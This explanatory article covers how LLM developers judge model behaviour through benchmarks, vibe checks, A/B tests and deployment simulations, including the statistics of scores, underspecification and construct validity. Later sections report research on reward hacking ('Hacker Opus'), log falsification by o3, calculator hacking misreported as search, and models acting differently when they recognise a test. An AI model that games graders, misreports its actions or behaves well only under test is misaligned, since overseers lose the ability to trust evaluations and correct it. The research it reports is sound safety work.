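# Benchmarks and "vibes" as stand-ins for the behaviour LLM developers want

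## The behaviour developers want and how they judge whether they have it

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Companies such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, sell access to these models as assistants that answer questions, write software and carry out tasks on a computer. Before releasing a new model, a company has to decide whether the model behaves as intended. It can't look this up, so it relies on substitutes. Some are scores on evaluation sets, which are fixed collections of inputs with a rule for scoring the model's outputs. An evaluation set used to compare models, usually by a single score, is called a benchmark. Others are the impressions of people who have spent time with the model, known informally as "vibes".

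Developers train a model's behaviour rather than writing it line by line, as they would ordinary software. In pre-training, as Posit's *AI Newsletter 2026-01-30* (2026) explains, the model acquires general knowledge by predicting the next word across massive amounts of text. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company first trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates them, and an update makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely. The signals reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the company's written rules. The signals' relative weights shape the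 model's behaviour, and OpenAI concedes that each signal "has its quirks". Developers find out how the model behaves by examining it after training.

### Why nobody can observe the target

Target behaviour is how a developer wants its model to act in all the situations it will meet in use. Some developers publish a description of this behaviour, called a behaviour specification. OpenAI has issued successive versions of its Model Spec since 2024, and in January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude, which it also uses in training. The *Model Spec* (2025) states that OpenAI's production models do not yet fully reflect it, and Anthropic warns that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that OpenAI usually aims the text zero to three months ahead of the present. Training may lag behind the text or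 accidentally teach something that contradicts it. A model can also give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then go wrong in situations unlike those it trained on.

Someone might tell an LLM that their manager has humiliated them in a meeting again and that they want to resign tomorrow, and ask whether they should. Such messages are common. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) took a random sample of 1 million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered it for unique users, and used a classifier to find about 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. Careers accounted for 26% of these, or nearly 10,000 conversations.

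The developer cannot observe its target behaviour on such requests, partly because people have not sent most of them yet. Next month's users will differ in savings, visa status, health, family and temper, and will phrase the question in ways nobody has written yet. OpenAI describes a long tail of contexts and edge cases that appear only at scale, and accepts that no training process can cover them all.

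Even a developer that could read every future conversation in advance would still have to recognise a good answer. The question about resigning has no answer key, as a maths problem does, and no instrument measures how good advice is. OpenAI acknowledges in its explanation of the Model Spec that models often work where there is no one morally correct answer that everyone can agree on. Anthropic treats it as an open question what good guidance from an AI means and how to measure it. Its transcripts do not show whether Claude changed anybody's mind, or whom the person would have asked instead. Following up with people for a year would help, but only partly, because someone can resign on bad advice and still do well by luck.

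Developers have only partly stated what they want. Anthropic is clear that it is sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement with the user, to tell someone that quitting tomorrow without a plan "sounds like the right call". But two employees could read the same specification and disagree about how hard the model should press a person who has already decided. OpenAI compares the Model Spec to a written constitution, which cannot anticipate every case and needs later rulings to fill it in. It also says it does not aim to write down everything that matters.

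These obstacles call for different remedies. Collecting more conversations helps cover the large number of situations, but it does almost nothing to establish which answers are good. If the developer has not decided what behaviour it wants, it must do so before any measurement can help.

Developers therefore measure a proxy, something observable that people use in place of what they want to know. Researchers describe benchmarks this way too. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) give the example of "intelligence", which nobody can measure directly, so researchers build measurable stand-ins for it. On their account, a benchmark is only as good as the link between the stand-in and the real thing.

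### What developers check before a release

In May 2025, OpenAI described its four-part release review while explaining why it had shipped and then withdrawn an update that made its GPT-4o model flatter users.

Offline evaluations test a model before it reaches real users. OpenAI's datasets cover mathematics, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness, and each dataset has its own scoring rule. The company treats the results as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users".

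The second part is what OpenAI calls "vibe checks". Experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well spend significant time talking to each new model, looking for problems that automated tests and user experiments might miss. They consider whether the responses feel helpful, respectful and in keeping with the Spec's values. They see the model's behaviour only in the conversations they think to have, and OpenAI acknowledges that the checks involve some judgement and taste.

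OpenAI's safety evaluations focus on direct harm by malicious users and also cover answers to high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. OpenAI won't launch a model that fails to meet its safety bar on these evaluations. As of May 2025, it generally didn't block launches over tests for hallucination (false statements that the model presents as fact) or deception, which it used more to track overall progress. For its most advanced models, OpenAI also checks for the ability to cause severe harm, for instance through cyberattacks or biological weapons, and has people inside and outside the company attack the model to find weaknesses.

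The last method is small A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions to randomly chosen groups of users and compares what the groups do or say. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, preferences between two responses shown side by side, and patterns of use. The users are the judges, though they may not have meant to judge anything when the company relies on their patterns of use.

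Nathan Lambert, a researcher outside the company, calls this four-part review standard practice in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025) and estimates that it produces on the order of hundreds of signals per release. He warns that a team with so many numbers easily comes to believe they are complete and gives less weight to whatever they don't measure.

Anthropic describes its practice across several documents from 2026. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for teams that build agents (models that use tools over many steps), compares six methods:

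- automated evaluations
- monitoring of the live product
- A/B tests
- user feedback
- reading transcripts by hand
- structured studies with trained raters

Automated evaluations can run on every change without affecting users, but they create false confidence if their inputs do not resemble real use. A/B tests measure what happens to actual users, but they take days or weeks and reveal little about what caused a difference. User feedback turns up problems nobody anticipated, but it is sparse and comes only from people who choose to send it. Anthropic compares combining these methods to stacking slices of Swiss cheese, because one method can catch problems that another misses.

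Using both evaluations and people's impressions works as long as they miss different problems, but sometimes they miss the same ones. In spring 2026 users complained that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the software and settings around the model, and reports that neither internal use nor evaluations reproduced the problems at first. One change was an instruction to keep answers short, which had passed several weeks of internal testing with no regressions in the evaluations the company ran. One evaluation showed a 3% drop, but only when staff later ran a broader set. Anthropic promised, among other remedies, that more of its staff would use the exact version the public gets, which means that some of the people forming impressions had been using a different one.

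Anthropic's documents differ on how much impressions of a model should count. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released only to selected partners, contains the company's first "Impressions" section, which Anthropic says it added because formal evaluations often miss the subtler parts of a model's character. It tells readers to treat these observations as illustrations, not as evidence for or against the formal results. Two months earlier, Anthropic's *Behind the model launch* (2026) had said that early customers' assessments directly shape the version the company ships. One of these customers, the app-building company Lovable, ran benchmarks on Claude Opus 4.6 while its engineers did vibe checks by building apps with it. The piece is promotional and features happy customers, but it does suggest that impressions matter in practice.

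### Where a proxy and the target come apart

A little notation makes it easier to state how these checks can mislead. It is not standard, and none of the developers above uses it. Let D* stand for real use: all the inputs that people will send the model, each counted as often as it occurs. For an input x, write M(x) for the model's response and u(x, M(x)) for how good that response is by the developer's full standard, including the parts it has never written down. The target is the average of u over real use:

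U = average of u(x, M(x)) over all x in D*

A benchmark replaces this with an average of n scores s on items x₁ to xₙ that somebody chose:

S = [s(x₁, M(x₁)) + … + s(xₙ, M(xₙ))] / n

A vibe check does not produce an average at all. One person tries a few prompts z₁ to zₖ of their own and forms a single overall verdict:

V = v(M(z₁), …, M(zₖ))

Defining the target as an average is already a simplification. A developer may care most about rare disasters, in which case u has to weight them very heavily.

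Now let D be the pool of possible items from which the benchmark's makers drew theirs. Write S(D) for the score the model would get on the whole pool, and U(D) for the true quality of its responses there. If s and u share a scale, the benchmark's error splits into three parts:

S − U = [S − S(D)] + [S(D) − U(D)] + [U(D) − U]

The three brackets correspond, in order, to the errors from too few cases, wrong scoring and wrong inputs. Adding items from the same pool shrinks only the first error. Ordinary statistics can estimate only that error from the scores themselves, because the other two contain u, which nobody can observe directly. The errors can have opposite signs and partly cancel, so a benchmark score may be close to the true value by accident.

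A test based on the question about resigning can easily have the wrong inputs. A test writer tends to produce one clean message, while real users often send a long, one-sided story, and some argue when they dislike the reply. In Anthropic's sample, an automated classifier found sycophancy in 18% of the guidance conversations where people pushed back, compared with 9% where they did not. The classifier makes mistakes, but if the difference is roughly right, a test made only of single messages would miss the conditions in which the model does worst. Academic benchmarks seldom resemble real use. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from conference papers published between 2018 and 2024, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.

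A test with perfect inputs can still score responses wrongly. Anthropic's classifier looked at whether Claude was willing to push back, held its position under challenge, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. A response could meet all these criteria and still be poor advice, for example to a nurse who has another job offer and good reason to leave an unsafe ward tomorrow. Users' thumbs-up ratings can instead favour too much agreement, because people enjoy hearing that they are right. Scoring can also be wrong on tasks with definite answers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 42% when Anthropic first ran it on CORE-Bench, a test of whether agents can reproduce published research results. According to Anthropic, a researcher then found that the grading rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous and that nobody could reproduce some of the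 tasks exactly. With these faults fixed and a less restrictive setup around the model, it scored 95%.

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a benchmark that OpenAI built from its own specification, the Model Spec. The benchmark shows the problem of too few cases, with 596 prompts to test 225 separate clauses. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response from 1 to 7 five times, and a response complies if the median grade is 6 or 7. Overall compliance was 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking. If the prompts were independent random draws, which they are not quite, a score of 87% would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The 17-point improvement on GPT-4o is therefore far too large to be explained by chance, but the two-point gap between the newer models means little. Only 16% of the benchmarks in the review by Bean and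 colleagues used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Scores for single clauses are much less precise than the overall score, since each clause has between two and three prompts on average, and three prompts allow only four possible scores. Guo and Wolfe call the result a "low-resolution view". They also caution against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often such cases occur, which is the problem of wrong inputs again.

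A vibe check covers far fewer cases still. If a model gives reckless advice in one of every fifty conversations about resigning, a tester who tries five such conversations has roughly a 90% chance of seeing nothing wrong (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). Testers also write their own prompts, which may not resemble anyone else's. However, an experienced tester has an advantage over a fixed scoring rule, because they can object to something no one thought to write a rule about. An A/B test, by contrast, takes its inputs from real use, and has many of them if enough people take part, but a click or a return visit is weak evidence of whether the advice about the job was good.

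## What a good test score leaves open about behaviour in use

A developer whose model does well on a test would like to conclude that it will also do well with users. That conclusion rests on five claims:

1. The model acted as intended on the test items.
2. It would do about as well on other items from the same pool.
3. Users will meet the same system that took the test.
4. Whatever makes the model act well on the test items also makes it act well on inputs unlike them.
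5. The model acts no differently because it is taking a test.

The score is direct evidence only about the test items. Even for those items, it is sound evidence only if the scoring rule measures the quality the developer has in mind (construct validity), the model did not see the answers in training, and nobody picked the best of many results. Statistics can estimate how much luck in the choice of items affected the score, and careful engineering can make the tested system match the one users get. Inputs unlike the test's are harder to account for, and models that recognise tests are harder still.

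### How much of a score is luck

Suppose a model gets 300 of 500 items right, a score of 60%. Another 500 items from the same pool would probably have given a slightly different count. If the items are independent draws, the standard error of a proportion p measured on n of them is

√[p(1 − p)/n] = √(0.6 × 0.4/500) ≈ 0.022

The usual 95% margin is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 4.3 percentage points, so the model's score on the whole pool could plausibly lie anywhere from 55.7% to 64.3%. Halving the margin takes four times as many items. The margin is wider when comparing two models. If both score near 60% on separate sets of 500 items, the difference between their scores has a margin of about 6 points. Testing both on the same items usually narrows it, because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

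Some well-known tests are much smaller. GPQA-Diamond has 198 hard multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently of the developers, reports standard errors of 2 to 3.2 percentage points for its own GPQA-Diamond scores. Two models a couple of points apart on such a test may be equally good.

A model can pass a large test and still have rare failures. Suppose testers hold 1,000 conversations with a model and find no dangerous advice. If the true rate of dangerous advice is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.003. The testers can therefore rule out rates above roughly 0.3% at 95% confidence, but not lower rates. A rate of 0.3% would mean 3,000 dangerous answers in a million conversations. After n clean conversations, the upper limit is close to 3/n, so lowering it to one in a million would take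 about 3 million clean conversations.

The limit is often higher than 3/n. The formula is valid only if the testers drew their conversations independently and at random from real use. If they wrote 20 scenarios and reworded each one 50 times, and the rewordings make little difference, the test is closer to 20 trials than to 1,000, and 20 trials without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as about 14%. The formula also requires that the testers notice every bad answer. If they miss half of them, the limit for 1,000 conversations doubles to 0.6%.

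### What exactly took the test

A model runs on a company's servers, with the developer's instructions, a set of settings, and software that lets it use tools. Epoch AI looked at how much each of these can shift the score of an unchanged model.

Testers have few choices to make when running GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 questions with four possible answers each. They add only an instruction and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. But the common programs for running the test word the instruction differently, and their default temperatures range from 0 to 1. When Epoch tried different instructions and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* repeats that range as evidence of unreliable testing but omits Epoch's caveat that the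 differences were not statistically significant with 198 questions, and that scores varied similarly when it repeated a single configuration.

The surrounding software matters far more for agents. An agent is operated by a scaffold, a program that gives it instructions and tools and passes results back to it. On SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix bugs in real software, Epoch found that changing only the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and the score of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model, by up to 15. Developers sometimes advertise smaller differences as progress between model generations.

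The widest variation came from the API provider, the company whose servers run the model and return its answers. Epoch sent the same open models to many providers and averaged four runs of GPQA-Diamond on each. GLM-4.6, another open model, scored around 80% through some providers and below 40% through others, according to The Decoder's reading of Epoch's chart. Some providers returned empty or unfinished answers, or refused requests because too many arrived at once. One provider never received the setting for how long gpt-oss should reason, so its low, medium and high settings all performed the same. Epoch counted failed requests as wrong answers in this experiment, which it does not normally do for published scores, so the gap reflects the quality of the service as well as the model, and both affect the answers users get.

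Despite these findings, developers rarely seem to exaggerate their published scores by much, at least in one simple comparison. For eight leading models released between 2023 and 2025, Epoch compared the developer's figure on GPQA-Diamond (for one model, a third party's figure that the developer endorsed) with its own reruns. The largest gap was 2.8 points, and none was statistically significant. Six of the eight published scores were higher than Epoch's, though the average difference was only 0.7 points. The reruns have standard errors of 2 to 3 points, so the comparison can't detect small exaggerations.

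A company that controls a whole product can test the exact combination of model, software and settings that it ships, but it has to test again whenever one of them changes. Anthropic found this when an instruction to keep answers short made Claude Code worse. Testing is harder for a company that sells access to a model for others to build on, because its customers write their own instructions and connect their own tools. The company's score comes from one arrangement out of thousands, and Epoch's results for scaffolds suggest that scores for the others could differ by ten points or more.

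### Two models with the same score

Suppose neither chance nor the test's setup distorts the score. A developer writes 500 messages from people who want to resign tomorrow and have no savings or other job. Each message opens a new conversation, and a good response raises the risks. Model A has learned to raise the risks whenever the person has no plan. Model B has learned to raise them in its first reply and to agree with the user from then on. Both models score 100% because the test covers only first replies.

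| Situation | Good response | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No plan, opening message (the entire test) | Raise the risks | Raises the risks | Raises the risks |
| No plan, user has argued back | Raise the risks | Raises the risks | Agrees with the user |
| Sound plan, opening message | Support the decision | Supports the decision | Raises the risks |
| Sound plan, user has argued back | Support the decision | Supports the decision | Agrees with the user |

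If the four situations are equally common in real use, A responds well every time and B half the time. They behave in opposite ways in the two middle rows. Another 5,000 messages of the original kind would shrink the margin of error but leave A and B tied, while a single message in which the user argues back would break the tie.

Other rules besides A and B would also pass the test. A rule picks one of two responses in each of four situations, so there are 16 possible rules, and half of them get the tested situation right. In general, if a test holds k yes-or-no features fixed, 2 to the power of (2ᵏ − 1) different rules achieve a perfect score. That is 8 rules with two features and more than 2 billion with five.

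Models with the same test score can behave differently in use, a problem machine-learning researchers call underspecification. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare it to a set of equations with more unknowns than equations. Many pairs of numbers satisfy x + y = 10, and the equation doesn't favour any of them. Developers normally check a trained model on held-out examples, which come from the same source as the training data but aren't used in training. They argue that many different models can do equally well on these examples while acting differently elsewhere. If the developer selects only for held-out performance, choices that nobody thought important determine which of these models the developer gets. So even when one of the top-scoring models is sound, the developer has no assurance of getting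 it.

Underspecification differs from the more familiar problem of misleading data. D'Amour and colleagues cite a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the ink marks surgeons draw around suspicious lesions. The marks helped to predict the diagnosis in the training images, so a model that ignored them would have scored worse. Training on data like that should produce the same mistake every time, whereas underspecification should produce models that behave differently from one training run to the next.

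D'Amour and colleagues trained models repeatedly, changing only details that do not affect the held-out score, such as the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. They then gave the models stress tests, which probe particular kinds of behaviour that the held-out examples do not cover. The stress-test results varied from model to model, whereas misleading data alone would have made all the models do worse by about the same amount. This variation appeared in image recognition, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records, and it affected how robust and fair the models were.

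In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several models together and penalised them for relying on the same features. For questions about photographs, this produced three models that gave identical answers on most of the training and validation data but relied on different parts of the picture. They conclude that scores on familiar data cannot identify the model that will do best on unfamiliar data "without further assumptions", though they acknowledge that other researchers had suggested otherwise.

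Much depends on those assumptions, because training does not pick among the 2 billion rules at random. A language model trained on a great deal of human advice may well learn to respond to "this person has no plan" more readily than to "this is the opening message", and if so the developer will tend to get Model A. Developers also test far more broadly than on held-out examples alone, and each new kind of test rules out some of the candidates. But a perfect score on the original 500 messages does not support the further assumption that training favours the sensible rule.

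Repeating the experiment with random seeds on a large language model would mean paying to train it many times, and the recent evidence is less direct. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an August 2026 study in which Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find. Many of these were faulty or impossible, so the way to get a good grade was to cheat. The resulting model, "Hacker Opus", cheated freely on graded tasks. On alignment tests unrelated to grading or hacking, it did no worse than the normal model. For instance, it refused to help with a terrorist plot and refused to escape onto the internet when urged to. The researchers could get it to do these things when they told it that they would grade its work and made the grader visible.

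Hacker Opus and the normal model look alike on ordinary alignment tests but act differently under a condition those tests leave out, though their training differed in more than the seed. Nobody could have predicted from the training tasks that the effects of Hacker Opus's narrow bad training would stay within graded tasks. Astral Codex Ten contrasts this result with 2025 work by Owain Evans and others, who trained a model to write insecure code and found that it then gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. In that model, the effects of narrow bad training spread almost everywhere.

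### When the model recognises the test

Test writers can account for many features of a conversation by varying them, for example by adding users who argue back, users with sound plans and users who write in Portuguese. They cannot vary the fact that the model is being tested, because every item is part of a test and real conversations are not. A model that behaves well only when a situation looks like a test can therefore get a perfect score and behave badly in use.

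Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested, is for this reason the hardest case. In the notation of the previous section, a developer wants the average of u(x, M(x)) over real use, but M may respond to x differently when it takes x for a test. More items, better grading and wider coverage do not solve this, because all the observations are still made under test conditions. The problem also grows as models improve. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from late 2026, explains that stronger models are better at noticing invented data, inconsistent responses from tools and obstacles that look planted. A new generation of models may easily recognise a test environment that seemed realistic to the previous one.

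Researchers can look in a model's written reasoning for signs that it is aware of being tested. In March 2026 OpenAI, which studies this awareness with the testing organisation Apollo Research, traced such signs back through the training of o3, a model it had released in 2025. It examined reinforcement learning aimed at capability, which came before any safety training and included no alignment tests. During this training, the share of runs on alignment tests in which o3 reasoned that it was taking an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%. The share stayed at zero on capability tests, which suggests that o3 had not simply begun to call every test an alignment test. However, it did reason more about graders and oversight on both kinds of test.

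A model's written reasoning can also stop being informative. One test in that work gives the model a chance to falsify a log to avoid a penalty. Between late capability training and the released version of o3, the share of runs with reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, and the share with bad actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether a model has learned to act well for the right reasons or has learned not to write down its reasoning about graders or oversight.

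Anthropic therefore also looks at a model's internal activity while it works. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports that Anthropic found signs that Claude Mythos Preview was privately considering whether it faced a test in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests in April 2026. Of the turns in these conversations, 1.1% contained a written mention and a further 6.5% showed only internal signs, so anyone relying on the text alone would have missed most of them. Anthropic's June system card for Claude Mythos 5 called the rates "significant, and not always verbalized". Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reported that the model mentioned evaluation significantly more often than its predecessors had.

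*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes a stricter measure from the November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2. A judge model scores each transcript from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that internal readings connect awareness of a test with a concrete choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. The 29% for Mythos Preview comes from a different measure and is not comparable. OpenAI also found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi). All these figures may be too low. *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* (Kumari) reports that Anthropic accepts its models may recognise tests more consistently than its researchers believe.

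Cheema complains that Anthropic gives little indication of how much evaluation awareness changes Mythos 5.2's behaviour, or in which direction. A developer can do nothing useful with a rate of 43% without knowing both. In May 2026 Anthropic had described the effects in Claude Opus 4.8 as "only modest". It had tried to measure them more directly in an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, by suppressing the internal activity associated with evaluation awareness. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the model then became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, while results on other tests changed little. Anthropic offers two explanations. The model may behave worse when it does not suspect a test, in which case the evaluations were too favourable. Or suspicion may be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as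 suspicious of a real criminal.

A simpler approach is to tell the model about the test and see whether its behaviour changes. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a coding environment that contains a tempting shortcut, adding one line at the start to say that the environment was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it, while its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% and 53%. Peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days on a single environment and calls the result very tentative. If the result holds, an evaluator who included the line would have found about a fifth as much cheating by Fable 5.2 as one who left it out.

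A test can also understate how well models behave in use. OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models did on a test of whether agents respect warnings with how they acted in comparable situations from real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models' reasoning mentioned evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use.

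Hsu and Arnesen's explanation is that many of the models misidentified the test. An agent that meets a warning halfway through a task may correctly infer that the testers want it to obey. Or it may mistake the warning for a prompt injection, instructions that an attacker has planted in the material an agent reads, and infer that the testers want it to carry on. Runs in which the model guessed correctly succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for runs in which it guessed the opposite. Some other difference between the runs might have explained both the guesses and the results, so Hsu and Arnesen also varied what they told the models about the test. Telling them only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct aim raised their scores substantially, and telling them the wrong aim lowered their scores. The test cases matched real cases only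 approximately, and six models from one company are a small sample, but the intervention makes the explanation hard to dismiss.

A developer cannot correct for evaluation awareness by subtracting a fixed amount from every safety score, because a score may already be too low. Scores can still help rank models. OpenAI reports that models that did better on the test of warnings also tended to do better in real use, even though their test scores did not match their actual success rates.

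How much bad behaviour a model's awareness of being tested can hide depends on which tests it recognises. Suppose a model recognises 43% of tests and never misbehaves in those, and that they are otherwise like the rest. If the measured rate of misbehaviour is 1%, the rate in unrecognised tests must be 1%/0.57, or about 1.75%. The developer has then underestimated the rate by 43%, which is tolerable for many purposes. But the recognised tests are unlikely to be like the rest, because a scenario that offers an obvious opportunity to do harm is also the one most likely to look staged. If the model recognises mainly those scenarios, the remaining 57% of tests contain few such opportunities, and good behaviour in them is poor evidence of what the model would do with a real one.

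### Tests built from real conversations

One way to make tests harder for models to recognise is to build them from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took recent ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each off after a user message, and had an unreleased model write the next reply. Language models acting as graders then counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool or producing forbidden sexual content. After the release, the researchers checked their forecasts by applying the same graders to real traffic. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four models in the GPT-5 series.

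GPT-5.2 mistook simulated conversations for tests about as rarely as it did real ones. When the researchers asked whether a conversation came from a test or from ordinary use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For each of six groups of conventional tests, the figure was between 98.9% and 100%. These groups included mathematics and coding problems as well as tests of scheming, and the model could often recognise a test from something as plain as the format of an exam question. It mentioned alignment tests unprompted much less often, in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% in the conventional alignment tests. A model can evidently recognise a test when asked but not mention it otherwise.

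The forecasts were useful, though some missed badly. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so for a true rate of 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common from one model to the next, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's existing test, which uses real prompts that earlier models had failed on, was right in 7 of 13. This comparison covers only forbidden content, because the older test does not address the other categories.

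Williams and colleagues also compared their simulation with a forecast of no change from the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories but no better overall. This is only limited evidence against the method because nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and a no-change forecast is hard to beat when little changes. Of the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was more accurate in 8. But before release, a developer does not know which categories will change that much.

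The largest error was for what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. To find out why, the researchers used GPT-5.4 to regenerate its own conversations, so that any remaining difference had to come from the simulation. Most of the largest errors did. The researchers estimate that with a perfect copy of the real environment, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Although the test used real inputs, its setup still affected the results, as Epoch found with scaffolds and providers.

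Realistic simulations of use are much harder to build for agents. A single task may involve hundreds of commands that read or change files, and running an unreleased model on live systems would risk the damage the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues used another language model to simulate the tools' responses, giving it the original conversation, the project's files, examples of past responses and read-only access to network services. Before the simulator had all this help, a judge comparing a real and a simulated ending mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. With the help, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. According to Infobae, OpenAI has since warned that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when it is based on real conversations.

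Outsiders cannot use OpenAI's private records, but they can run a less accurate version of the same test with WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat, compared with 1.75 with recent private data.

Past conversations also reflect what people asked of the previous model. If a new model can do something its predecessor couldn't, users will make requests that don't appear in the old records. Once a new kind of failure has occurred, developers can add tests for it. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that it had built some tests from failures of a long-running agent seen in internal use, and that improving on these tests led to safer behaviour in production.

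OpenAI does not expect its simulation to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. A disaster that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million. To study such rare failures, developers still have to construct extreme situations, which are the scenarios that models most easily recognise as tests.

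## When a benchmark measures the quality it is named after

A developer who reports that a model scored 80% on a "reasoning" benchmark is claiming that the model got 80% of the questions right and that the questions test reasoning. A large test, clean training data and careful engineering can support the score, but they don't show that the benchmark tests the quality its creator named it after. The same is true of benchmarks named after "honesty" or "harmlessness", which are meant to show whether a model behaves as its developer wants.

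Psychologists have been arguing about such names since the 1950s. Between 1950 and 1954, a committee of the American Psychological Association worked out what test makers should investigate before publishing a test, and introduced the term construct validity. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, then explained the idea at length. Their 1955 paper *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* defines a construct as an attribute that psychologists suppose people have and assume is reflected in their test performance.

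Some tests don't need a construct. An employer who has applicants manipulate blocks only needs to check that the scores predict something that matters on the job. A spelling test needs a fair sample of the words pupils should know. But no single outcome settles how anxious someone is, and there is no agreed pool of questions about anxiety to sample from, so a psychologist who wants to measure anxiety has to argue from indirect evidence.

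Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test, X, whose scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation of 0 means that two measures have no linear relation, and 1 means that they have a perfect positive one.) That correlation is enough to predict sweating, but it doesn't show that X measures proneness to anxiety, because ambitious students might sweat too. Suppose further studies find that X correlates at 0.45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of how tense a student is and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with social class or career aims. These results would count against ambition as the explanation, and would support anxiety if the current theory of anxiety predicts this pattern.

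### Five kinds of evidence

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, apply this way of thinking to generative AI. Their main example is a measure of how much of a system's output demeans social groups. It counts patterns of language such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the count measures what its makers want:

| Kind of validity | Question | Example for the count of demeaning text |
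|---|---|---|
| Face | Does the test look reasonable? | A colleague notices that the patterns leave out common slurs |
| Content | Do the items cover the whole quality and nothing else? | People with disabilities object that the patterns leave out calling them "inspirational" |
| Convergent | Do the scores agree with other measures of the same quality? | Human annotators and a trained classifier give similar counts |
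| Discriminant | Do the scores differ from measures of other qualities? | Text that is hostile but demeans no group gets a low count |
| Criterion | Do the scores track an outcome that people care about? | Outputs with high counts draw more complaints from users |

The terms vary from author to author. Wallach and colleagues, for instance, group the complaints under "hypothesis validity". They consider face validity subjective and think it needs other support. A test can look right and still have gaps in its content. One example is the AIME, an American mathematics exam whose questions many benchmarks could easily borrow. Candidates sit it without a calculator, so its questions use numbers that are easy to handle. Bean and colleagues point out that success on those questions would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are difficult for LLMs. Mathematics benchmarks have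 also had problems with discriminant validity. Wallach and colleagues cite a finding that some scores correlate with how often particular numbers appear in a model's training data, which should be unrelated to mathematical skill.

### Two reasoning tests and a vocabulary test

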